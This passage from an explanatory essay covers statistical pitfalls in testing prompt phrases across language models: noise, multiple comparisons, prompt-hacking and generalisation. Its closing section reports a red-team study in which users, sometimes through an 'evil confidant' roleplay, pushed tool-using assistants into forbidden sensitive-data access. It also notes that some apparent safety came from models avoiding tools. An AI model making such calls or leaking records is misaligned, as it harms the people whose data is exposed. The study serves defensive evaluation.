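Even p = 0.16 is probably too low. The calculation relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many items follow a bell curve, but only two of the 50 differences here are nonzero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that error bars calculated this way are usually far too narrow for small tests, and recommends other methods below a few hundred items. An exact test of two gains and no losses gives p = 0.5, the chance that two coin tosses match.

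### Why more runs can't replace more questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the error into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. If a researcher runs prompts A and B on n questions, K times each, then

SE² = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n

Here ω² measures how much the prompt's true effect varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the score on a single question varies between runs. Increasing K shrinks only the σ terms, while increasing n shrinks all the terms.

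For example, suppose ω² is 0.01, so the effect on a single question typically differs from the average effect by 10 points, and each σ² is 0.08. With 50 questions, the standard error is 5.8 points for one run, 2.3 for ten and 1.5 for 100, and no number of runs can bring it below 1.4. A researcher who did 100 runs and looked only at the variation between them would report a standard error of 0.6 points.

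Repeated runs still help. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both kinds of noise on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers was usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if each answers every problem once and the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. But Wang criticises the confidence intervals reported by the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, because they are based only on variation between runs.

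These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the same passage, or translations of the same question, tend to go right or wrong together, so each one adds less information. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

where d_ic is the difference on question i in group c. If 100 questions form 20 groups of five that always change together, the clustered standard error is about 2.2 times the ordinary one, as it should be, because the test really contains only 20 independent items. In Miller's measurements on Anthropic's models, clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages. The PISA experiment on doubled prompts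 had a similar structure, with 25 questions in 43 languages, so its effective size is probably much closer to 25 than to 1,075.

Ten answers to one question are also a group, so an analysis that counts them as ten separate questions makes the same mistake. Wharton's third report seems to have avoided it. Its interval for the career sentence on Gemini 2.0 Flash is about 2.5 points either way. Treating all 4,950 answers per prompt as independent would have given at most 2.0 points.

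### Does temperature 0 remove the noise?

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness between runs, because this can turn that randomness into differences between questions, which more runs can't average out. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets a 60% question right and a 40% question wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run at the ordinary temperature also has a total variance of 1/4, so temperature 0 doesn't lower the total noise, and it prevents the researcher from reducing that noise by averaging over runs. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from randomness in the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice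 of questions at 0.2, but the total was the same.

Even at temperature 0, rounding errors can also change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the set-ups. With that much noise, one run of a baseline prompt and one run with a useless phrase added, on different set-ups, would typically differ by about 13 points. The standard deviation was about 2 points for the two non-reasoning models on AIME, and 1 to 2 points for all four models on the 500 problems of MATH500.

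The rounding errors are large enough to change a model's output because models usually calculate in 16-bit formats, which keep only a few significant digits. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but on another set-up "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose a different word. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so rounding can flip more near-ties, and more text can change after each flip. When Yuan and colleagues switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

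They attribute the changes in rounding partly to the unpredictable order in which parallel processes finish. Thinking Machines calls that explanation incomplete and points to changing batch sizes, as does *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent these changes, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. Software can remove the effect of batch size, but in the Thinking Machines test it increased the time for one job from 26 seconds to 42. Customers of a commercial model generally can't control how it does arithmetic or batches requests, so they need repeated runs even at temperature 0.

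### The best of 11 useless phrases

Suppose a researcher tests 11 phrases, none of which has any effect, and measures each gain with a standard error of 2 points. Some of the measured gains will be positive and some negative. The highest will average 3.2 points. The more phrases the researcher tries, the better the winner looks:

| Useless phrases tested | Average gain of the best one |
|---|---|
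| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 11 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |
| 162 | 5.3 points |

EmotionPrompt had 11 phrases, and Zheng and colleagues tested 162 personas. The figures in the table are for comparisons with independent errors. If the researcher compares all 11 phrases with a single baseline measurement, the comparisons share part of their error, and the average for the best phrase falls to about 2.2 points.

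Selection also inflates real effects, because the phrase with the highest score is likely to be both useful and lucky. Choosing the phrase on one set of questions and measuring its gain on another removes this inflation. A phrase that won only by luck will then gain nothing on average. A larger test also helps because it lowers the standard error, and the inflation is proportional to that error. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the best of 11 useless phrases gains only 0.8 points on average.

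### Eighty comparisons with a baseline

In Meincke and colleagues' experiment with tips and threats, 15 of 80 comparisons were significant, when about four were expected by chance. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 15 or more only about once in 100,000 experiments. They aren't independent, because all eight prompt additions on a given model and test are compared with the same baseline, and an unluckily low baseline score would make all eight look good. Chance would therefore produce 15 or more significant results more often than that, but the excess is still good evidence that some additions changed some scores.

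The count does not show which of the 15 are real, and around four could be false alarms. It also includes both gains and losses, such as the losses from the "Email" prompt, so it is not evidence that tips or threats help.

Holm's correction is one way to decide which individual results to trust. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and the procedure stops at the first failure. Suppose that four comparisons have these p-values:

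| p-value | Holm's cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | Not significant, so stop |
| 0.600 | (not needed) | Not significant |

Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. It also makes the test miss more real effects, so failing the test does not prove that a phrase is useless. Joshi and colleagues applied the correction to their four hypotheses about emotional prompts. The two losses against neutral prompts had p-values of about 0.02, which is above the cutoff for both the smallest and the second-smallest of four p-values.

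The outcome also depends on which comparisons the researcher counts together. In Wharton's report, the career sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on GPQA by 4 points, with p = 0.002. This result passes if the researcher counts only the eight comparisons for that model and test, because the strictest cutoff is then 0.006. It fails if the researcher counts all 80. The strictest cutoff is then 0.0006, and only 15 of the p-values were below 0.05, too few for the procedure to relax the cutoff to 0.002. Someone who wants to know whether any of these additions works on any of these models should count all 80. Someone who planned to study only Gemini 2.0 Flash on GPQA could reasonably count eight, but only if they made that choice before seeing the results.

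Cai and colleagues did not correct their tone comparisons for multiple testing, reasoning that they had fixed a limited number of them in advance. Fixing comparisons in advance stops a researcher from picking the flattering ones afterwards, but it doesn't reduce the number of false positives among them. Comparisons between models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction.

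### Changing the prompt until something works

Correcting for multiple comparisons requires knowing how many were made. A researcher who tries 20 wordings and publishes one has made 20 comparisons, but the reader sees only one. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this to p-hacking, the practice of varying a statistical analysis until it gives a significant result. It also cites Morris's warning that leaving out the number and history of unsuccessful prompts makes a study hard to replicate.

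Developers naturally try several prompts while building something and report the one that worked, which need not be dishonest. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found signs of this selection in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For most models, the published score was higher than the median score over a range of plausible prompts.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the problem, examines research that uses language models to label texts. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as identifying a text's political ideology, with 18 models and several paraphrases of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced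 a significant effect. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction for 68.3% of the hypotheses.

A high figure is not surprising with so many combinations. Eighteen models and five wordings would give 90 attempts, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there would be at least one false positive 99% of the time. More worryingly, researchers who make one reasonable choice and stick to it would still reach a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models tested, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk, so careful wording gave little protection. The strongest warning sign was a result close to the significance cutoff. These figures are for labelling and may not apply to tests of accuracy, but trying many prompts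 and reporting one inflates results in both.

### Fixing the test in advance

In many sciences, researchers guard against selecting favorable results by preregistration: they publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they collect the data. This works less well for language models, because anyone can run an existing model in private and then register whatever worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. For the models they followed, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

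They tried this on two questions where they knew the true answer. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews were AI-generated, although all dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The team tested 11 combinations of prompt and settings on each model. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to choose the second day at least 53% of the time.

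On the next model, 17 of the 23 hacks for the reviews failed, as did 32 of the 44 for the diaries. The totals cover 20 models, including six that came out after the team registered the experiment in March 2026. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20, the first model released after registration.

Luck explains much of this, at least for the diaries. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads 31% of the time, so a score of 53% is easy to reach by chance. In the published results, about 25% of all valid diary scores reached it. A combination that had just succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, so its earlier success predicted almost nothing. This supports running a fresh test, but it is weak evidence that the hacks exploited anything specific to each model.

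To check whether a phrase really works on the model where the gain was first reported, a researcher should register the phrase, the analysis and the number of runs, then test that same model on new questions. A failure on a different model wouldn't settle the matter, because the original gain may have been luck or may have been real but limited to the first model. If someone else supplies the questions after registration, the researcher cannot have tested the phrase on them beforehand.

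### How many questions does a 2-point effect need?

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at p < 0.05, the number of questions must be about

n = 7.85 × (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / δ²

With the same illustrative values as before (ω² = 0.01 and each σ² = 0.08), detecting 2 points requires:

| Runs per question and prompt | Questions needed | Total answers, both prompts |
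|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,340 | 6,700 |
| 10 | 510 | 10,200 |
| 100 | 230 | 46,000 |

If new questions are easy to get, asking many questions once each is more efficient than asking a few many times. When the test set is fixed, extra runs are the only option, and they eventually stop helping. Under these assumptions, the smallest reliably detectable effect on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would be about 2 points, even with unlimited runs. On 50 questions with ten runs, it is more than 6 points.

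The assumed values are realistic for tone. Cai and colleagues ran each question ten times, and their published intervals for combined subjects imply that the differences on individual questions had a standard deviation of 12 to 20 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes roughly 280 to 790 questions. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969. That example contains an arithmetic error, and its assumptions give about 730.

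### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

To show that a phrase makes no practical difference, the researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, such as 1 point in either direction. An equivalence test then combines two tests, one to rule out a gain of 1 point or more and one to rule out a loss that large. Both succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between −1 and +1.

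Joshi and colleagues' comparison of positive and negative emotional prompts passes this test for any margin of half a point or more, because even the wider 95% interval ran from −0.34 to +0.42.

Cai and colleagues found no significant effect of tone on Gemini 2.0 Flash in any comparison. In the humanities, very polite prompts scored 0.30 points higher than very rude ones, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to +1.45. The 90% interval runs from about −0.7 to +1.3, so these data cannot rule out a 1-point advantage for politeness. They do rule out the 4-point advantage for rudeness that Dobariya and Kumar reported on GPT-4o, at least for this model and these subjects.

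An equivalence test needs more questions when the margin is smaller. Suppose a phrase has no average effect and the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 16 points. The test then needs about 550 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the average effect is within 2 points of zero, 2,200 for 1 point and 8,800 for half a point. Passing the test doesn't rule out larger effects on individual questions.

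## How can a general effect be told from one model's quirk?

Suppose researchers test a phrase on GPT-4o, fix their analysis in advance, use enough questions, and find the same gain on new ones. The effect is real on GPT-4o, but the folk claim was about language models in general, and they tested only one.

### The parts of a score

To see what such a test leaves out, write the score for a single answer as a sum:

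Y = μ + I_i + M_m + (IM)_im + x(δ + a_m + b_i + c_w + d_mw) + ε

Here x is 1 if the prompt contains the phrase and 0 for the baseline. The other terms are these:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average score over all models and items |
| I_i | How easy item i is |
| M_m | How good model m is |
| (IM)_im | How unusually good or bad model m is at item i |
| δ | The general effect of the idea behind the phrase |
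| a_m | How much more or less the idea helps model m than other models |
| b_i | How much more or less it helps on item i |
| c_w | How much better or worse wording w works than other wordings of the idea |
| d_mw | How well wording w happens to suit model m |
| ε | Random variation between runs |

Subtracting the baseline removes everything outside the brackets except the random variation. The folk claim is about δ, but a test with one model and one wording measures δ + a_m + c_w + d_mw. The item terms average out as the number of items grows, but a_m, c_w and d_mw are the same in every answer, so adding items does not remove them.

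With M models, W wordings, N items and K runs, the variance of the measured effect is

σ_a²/M + σ_c²/W + σ_d²/(MW) + σ_b²/N + 2σ_ε²/(MWNK)

Suppose the effect's standard deviation is 3 points between models, 1.5 between wordings and 15 between items, and ignore other sources of variation. A test of 300 items on one model with one wording then estimates the general effect with a standard error of 3.5 points. Increasing the test to 3,000 items lowers the standard error only to 3.4. Spreading 3,000 answers over five models, three wordings and 200 items would lower it to 1.9.

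In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 words. GPT-4 was right for 48.2% of 500 lists when the question came before the list, and for 76.2% when the list came first. Testing more lists would shrink the usual margin of error, which is about 4 points for 500 lists, but would not remove the 28-point gap between the two wordings.

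An error bar that ignores these terms becomes more misleading as the test grows. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had model judges score pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 100 pairs, ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000 pairs, only 78% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the result for one judge and prompt.

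### Nouns, verbs and models

The psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem in a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose that people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One researcher tests many volunteers on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that the nouns are easier. Another does the same with different words and finds that the verbs are easier. Both results are statistically significant and would hold up if new volunteers were tested with the same words, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general, because each set of words happens to favour one side.

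Treating the words in an experiment as a fixed effect is a mistake when the aim is to generalise to other words, because it assumes the chosen words are the only ones of interest. Treating them as a random effect makes them a sample and adds their variation to the error. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which tests that allowed for only one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

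Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the complaint to most of psychology. Researchers routinely treat their volunteers as a sample, but few treat their stimuli, tasks or research sites that way, although they clearly intend to generalise over those too. A reply, *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022), argues that this is too pessimistic and recommends incremental steps, such as combining results from many studies. Prompting researchers can take that advice more easily than psychologists, because adding a second model takes a few lines of code and some money, while adding a second laboratory can take months.

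### Letting the effect vary

The usual tool is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates both an average effect and how much it varies between groups. A random intercept (the M_m term) lets each language model have its own overall score. A random slope (the a_m term) lets the phrase have a different effect on each language model, so only the slope bears on whether the effect is general.

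*Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025), a study of prompts for personalised recommendations, set out to find prompts that work whatever the model. But its formula includes only an intercept for the model, so it assumes that each prompt adds the same amount for every model. That assumption can make an uncertain result look statistically significant. Suppose a prompt's effects on five models vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each effect is measured with a standard error of 1. The standard error of the average effect is 1.4 points if the analysis allows for that variation and about 0.4 if it assumes a common effect. An average gain of 1 point would be well within chance in the first analysis but significant in the second.

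*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding random slopes where they are needed, unless the software fails to fit them. The fit may well fail with only a few language models, and a researcher who then drops the slopes should not claim that the effect is general.

How large are the model terms in practice? Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Software rated the originality of the ideas and counted them. These were the shares of the variation:

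| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt, shared by all models | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The ten prompts had a largely general effect on originality, where the shared effect was three times as large as the part that depended on the model. Their effect on the number of ideas was largely model-specific, with the model-dependent part more than twice as large as the shared one. The originality result is weak evidence about folk phrases, though, because some of the prompts asked outright for unusual ideas. The experiment also used only one object, so it cannot be used to estimate how much the effects vary from item to item.

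Messing reanalyzed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, for 17 models and six harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies an agent's system prompt and tools and runs its working loop. After accounting for each model's general ability and each harness's general quality, Messing found that the effect of pairing a particular model with a particular harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The figure for changing one sentence in a prompt is probably lower, because a harness changes much more than wording.

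Some small prompt choices have a shared effect across models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. Labelling the options with capital instead of lowercase letters raised accuracy by an estimated 6 points on average, after adjusting for differences between models and test sets.

### What to expect from the next model

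Suppose researchers test a phrase on five models and find a mean effect of +0.5 points. The true effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each model's estimate has a standard error of 1 point. These numbers give two different intervals.

A 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect over all models of this kind:

0.5 ± 2.78 × √((3² + 1²)/5) = −3.4 to +4.4

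A 95% prediction interval describes where the effect on one new model is likely to fall:

0.5 ± 2.78 × √(3² + (3² + 1²)/5) = −8.7 to +9.7

The multiplier is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five models give only a rough estimate of how much effects vary. The extra 3² in the second formula accounts for the new model's own variation, which more testing on the old models can't reduce. Even if the researchers measured all five effects perfectly, the prediction interval would still run from −8.6 to +9.6.

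Testing 50 models instead of five would narrow the confidence interval for the average effect to between −0.4 and +1.4, but the prediction interval for a new model would still run from about −5.6 to +6.6. Researchers would know that the average effect is small, but not whether to use the phrase with a new model. If the effects follow a bell curve, the phrase would help about 57% of models and harm the other 43%.

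The prediction interval is the relevant one for a person choosing a prompt. With this much variation and only five models, it would exclude zero only if the mean effect exceeded 9 points. It can exclude zero for a smaller mean effect if the effect is nearly the same on every model.

Both intervals assume that the next model and the ones already tested are random draws from one population. Nobody samples models that way, and models change in a consistent direction as developers adopt new training methods. A prediction interval calculated in 2022 for "Let's think step by step", using large models of the time, would have been far too optimistic about models that reason by default. Messing treats models as fixed for a related reason, which is that researchers usually choose their judge models deliberately and don't want to generalise to others. That is sensible for a report about those models,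 but it doesn't support a claim about AI in general. *AMEL* (2026), which measured how earlier messages in a conversation bias a model's judgements, found a consistent pattern in 12 models from five providers but does not extend it to untested model families.

### Relatives count for less

Five models from one developer are not five independent pieces of evidence, because they share training data and methods. Models from different developers can be related too, if one learned from the other's outputs. If the effects on n models have a correlation of ρ with each other, they give as much information about the average as

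n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7.

In the persona experiment by Ji and colleagues, four of the eight models were Qwen models, and the average gain in expert depth depends heavily on how they are counted. Personas raised expert depth by 18 to 20 points (as a percentage of the scale) on the Qwen models, but changed it by −0.2 to 10.5 points on the models from four other developers. Counting all eight models equally gives an average gain of 12.0 points, which is highly significant. Counting each developer once gives 7.7 points, which is not significant (95% confidence interval about −2 to +17). The loss in meeting formal requirements holds up much better when counted by developer. It averages 25 points, and even the prediction interval for a new developer's model, 7 to 42 points, excludes zero.

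### A design that can support a general claim

The variance formula shows that a better test needs more than one of everything the claim covers, including several wordings of each idea. For the claim that high stakes improve answers, a researcher might write ten sentences about what depends on the answer, ideally with help from people who don't know which wordings have worked before. The versions must differ only in wording. In Messing's test on MMLU, accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they gave one. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

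The design also needs filler sentences that have nothing to do with stakes, such as a remark about the weather, with the same length and position as the sentence being tested. If a model scores 70% at baseline, 72% with filler and 73% with the career sentence, only 1 of the 3 points gained can come from what the sentence means. Several fillers are better than one, because each filler's wording has its own effect on the score. Kojima and colleagues' "Abrakadabra!" and Leviathan and colleagues' rows of full stops were controls of this kind, but most tests of tips, threats and politeness have none.

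A claim that a phrase makes "answers better" also covers many kinds of tasks, so a test of it should include open-ended tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. Besides accuracy, the test should record refusals, unreadable answers, broken formatting and length, which can all change when accuracy doesn't.

The models should come from different developers, and researchers should hold some of them back. They can explore freely on the rest, then write down the claim, the wordings and the analysis before running the held-back models. Models released after the plan is written make the best test, as in Thomas and colleagues' proposal. If a phrase has no general tendency and is equally likely to help or harm each new model, it has only a 1 in 32 chance of helping all of five unrelated models.

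Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, applied several of these controls in a trial named SPECFORM. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, turned short psychological theories into sets of equations. The trial tested whether the two models would produce more similar equations if the theory came as labelled instructions ("HOLD FIXED", "INTERVENE", "REQUIRED DIRECTION") rather than connected prose. Both formats contained the same statements, and their word counts differed by at most 3%. Each theory had two independently written wordings, and the trial covered every pairing of wordings between the two models, so that an effect that reversed with the wording could be detected rather than lost in the average.

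Panossian fixed and timestamped the criteria, and the sentences that each outcome would permit, before a public source of random numbers assigned the formats. A program compared the equations by changing their inputs and recording the outputs, so no model judged the results. The hypothesis failed on 89 of 108 criteria. When the program tried to match one model's version of a theory with the other's, the labelled format helped so little that the score stayed near chance, between 0.47 and 0.52 against a required 0.80. One of the 20 significance tests remained significant after a strict correction, but a second analysis planned in advance found a much smaller effect. Without the advance commitments, that one result could easily have been reported as the main finding.

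The trial's standard for support was very strict because every criterion had to pass, so the failure does not show that format has no effect. The trial also used no filler text, and both models came from one developer. Panossian therefore draws no conclusions about future models.

### Testing many wordings cheaply

A full grid of models, wordings and items is expensive, but most of its cells are predictable from the others. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, exploit this with a method called PromptEval. It gives each prompt template i a quality θ_i and each item j a difficulty β_j, and assumes that

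P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

The program runs a small, balanced selection of template-item pairs, estimates each template's quality and each item's difficulty from the results, and uses these estimates to predict the results for the remaining pairs. For example, on an item with a difficulty of 0.2, a template with a quality of 1.0 would have a 69% chance of success, and one with a quality of 0.5 would have a 57% chance. On MMLU, the program accurately estimated how scores were distributed over 100 templates, using only as many evaluations as running two templates in full. A researcher could run it with and without a phrase in the templates to see whether the whole distribution moves.

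PromptEval needs fewer evaluations because its formula assumes that a better template is better on every item. This literature gives reason to doubt that assumption, since wordings often help on some items and hurt on others. PromptEval can therefore describe average scores well but still be unsuitable for studying item-level effects. It also works on one model at a time, so it accounts for differences between wordings but not between models.

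Messing's method allocates a budget across several terms at once. It estimates the size of each term from a small pilot, then uses the variance formula to find which addition would reduce the error most. On MMLU, the best plan was to add questions first, then wordings once the questions ran out. With larger budgets, its error was about half that of a test with one wording. In a safety test graded by other models, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, at 44%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full grid cost 120 times as much and removed only another 5%.

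### When a quirk is worth having

Most people who write prompts use only one or two models, so they don't need a finding that holds for all models. If a company sends a million questions a month to one model, a 2-percentage-point gain in accuracy would give it 20,000 more right answers a month, whether or not other models show the same gain. The company would have no reason to reject a phrase that produces this gain just because the phrase has no general effect.

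Results from other models are still useful as a check on an uncertain measurement. A mixed-effects model pulls each model's measured effect towards the average:

estimate = mean + (measured − mean) × σ_a²/(σ_a² + SE²)

With the numbers from the earlier example, a measured gain of 4 points with a standard error of 1 gives an estimate of 3.7 points. If the standard error is 3, the estimate falls to 2.3, because the same gain is then more likely to be partly luck.

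A prompt with an average effect of zero can still be useful if someone can tell which items it helps. The invented phrase raised success from 50% to 80% on half the items and lowered it to 20% on the rest, so using it only on the items it helps would give a score of 65%. Ji and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025) that improved reasoning accuracy by choosing between an answer given with a persona and one given without. The gain depends on how accurate the choices are. In the invented example, choosing correctly 60% of the time raises the score by only 3 points, and choosing by coin toss doesn't raise it at all. A fair test compares the choosing method, on new items, with the best single prompt and with a program that chooses among meaningless variations.

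A simpler way to use the variation is to average over it. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), six models each gave scores with 58 different prompts. On Llama 4 Scout and Magistral, a few prompts did much better than the rest, while on DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 all 58 did about equally well. For every model except Gemma 3, the average of the 58 scores agreed with the reference scores better than the scores from any single prompt did. Averaging takes 58 times as many queries as using one prompt, but nobody has to know in advance which prompt suits which model.

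Someone who adopts a model-specific phrase still has to test it on fresh examples of their own task, using their actual system prompt and settings. They should check whether the phrase works better than filler text, whether it makes the answers more accurate or only easier for the software to read, and how it affects length, refusals and formatting. They also need to rerun the test whenever the model changes, and on a schedule as well, since a hosting company may not announce a change.

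### Grading a claim

Each grade below also requires what the grades above it require, except that an anecdote requires nothing.

| Grade | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | A few answers that looked better | The phrase may be worth testing |
| Single result | A baseline, enough items and an error bar that allows for the choice of items | This sentence changed this model's score on questions like these |
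| Model-specific effect | The gain recurs on new items, with several wordings, and exceeds that of filler | The idea helps this version of this model on this kind of task |
| Average effect | Several task types and developers, with a confidence interval for the mean that excludes zero | The idea helps such models on average, though perhaps not the next one |
| Robust effect | A prediction interval that excludes zero, and success on held-back models | The idea will probably help a new model of the same general kind |

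## Can a safety instruction in a prompt be relied on across models?

The weak results for tips, threats and flattery are no evidence that safety instructions fail. An instruction such as "Do not disclose confidential information" states what the operator wants, while a tip or a compliment adds no information about the task. The model is also able to follow such an instruction, because it only has to refrain from an action, such as sending an email.

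Most models obeyed Chun and Elkins' direct order to approve a loan, but Dokme and colleagues' instruction to disregard emotional details backfired on most of the models they tested. Neither result shows whether safety instructions work, which only tests of safety instructions can settle.

### Six models, three system prompts

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as assistants in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and IT. Each assistant had four or five tools, such as a search of clinical records, and all the tools returned invented data. In seven scenarios per field, a user tried to get data that the assistant should not access, sometimes with a trick such as asking it to play an "evil confidant".

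The neutral system prompt described the assistant's role and tools. The safety version added a paragraph that included "Do not access sensitive personal data without explicit permission." A third version added "Always call the relevant tools first to gather information before responding." A program then checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call. The table shows the percentage of interactions without one:

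| Model | Neutral | Safety instruction | Encouraged to use tools | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 points |

Comparing each pair of prompts on each model gives 18 comparisons. All 18 were significant at 0.05, and 16 stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of comparisons. The other two compared the neutral and tool-encouraging prompts on Claude and Kimi.

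Each percentage comes from about 756 interactions, but these repeat the same 42 scenarios, so the p-values look stronger than they should. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore repeated the analysis with one run per configuration, or about 84 interactions per percentage. Thirteen of the 16 results remained significant, including the gain from the safety instruction on all six models. (For DeepSeek, that is probably true only at the ordinary cutoff, since a gain of 17 points on 84 interactions has a p-value of about 0.02.)

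The safety instruction helped every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points. The average gain is 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 40, but the prediction interval for a seventh model runs from −3 to +59. That interval is wide partly because the models started at different levels. Claude was already at 80%, so it could not have gained 42 points. The six gains are more alike when measured in log-odds, and the prediction interval is then 0.3 to 2.4, which excludes zero. On that scale, a new model that avoided forbidden calls 30% of the time without the instruction would be expected to avoid them 37% to 83% of the time with it. There is therefore good reason to expect a similar model to improve, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The log-odds interval also doesn't account for the effect of wording, because the study used only one version of the instruction.

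The tool-encouraging prompt lowered the safe rate of five models by 5 to 15 points but raised DeepSeek's by 29.

### Safer, or just less active?

A model that calls no tools counts as safe, which partly explains DeepSeek's odd result. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, DeepSeek made fewer calls, an average of 1.8 per interaction instead of 3.4, though nobody knows why. Tool avoidance also explains most of Claude's lead. With the neutral prompt, Claude called no tools in 74% of interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In interactions with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

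The safety instruction may also have worked partly by reducing tool use, since it told models to explain a refusal "rather than proceeding with tool calls". DeepSeek's safe rate rose from 21% to 38% overall, but only from 14% to 19% among interactions in which it used a tool. Fewer forbidden calls still keep more people's records private. But an assistant that stops using its tools may also stop doing its job, so developers also have to measure whether it completes legitimate work.

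The instruction also reduced, on all six models, the share of interactions in which a model made a forbidden call and then repeated personal data in its answer. The share fell from 46% to 19% on GPT-5.2, for example, and from 48% to 33% on Grok.

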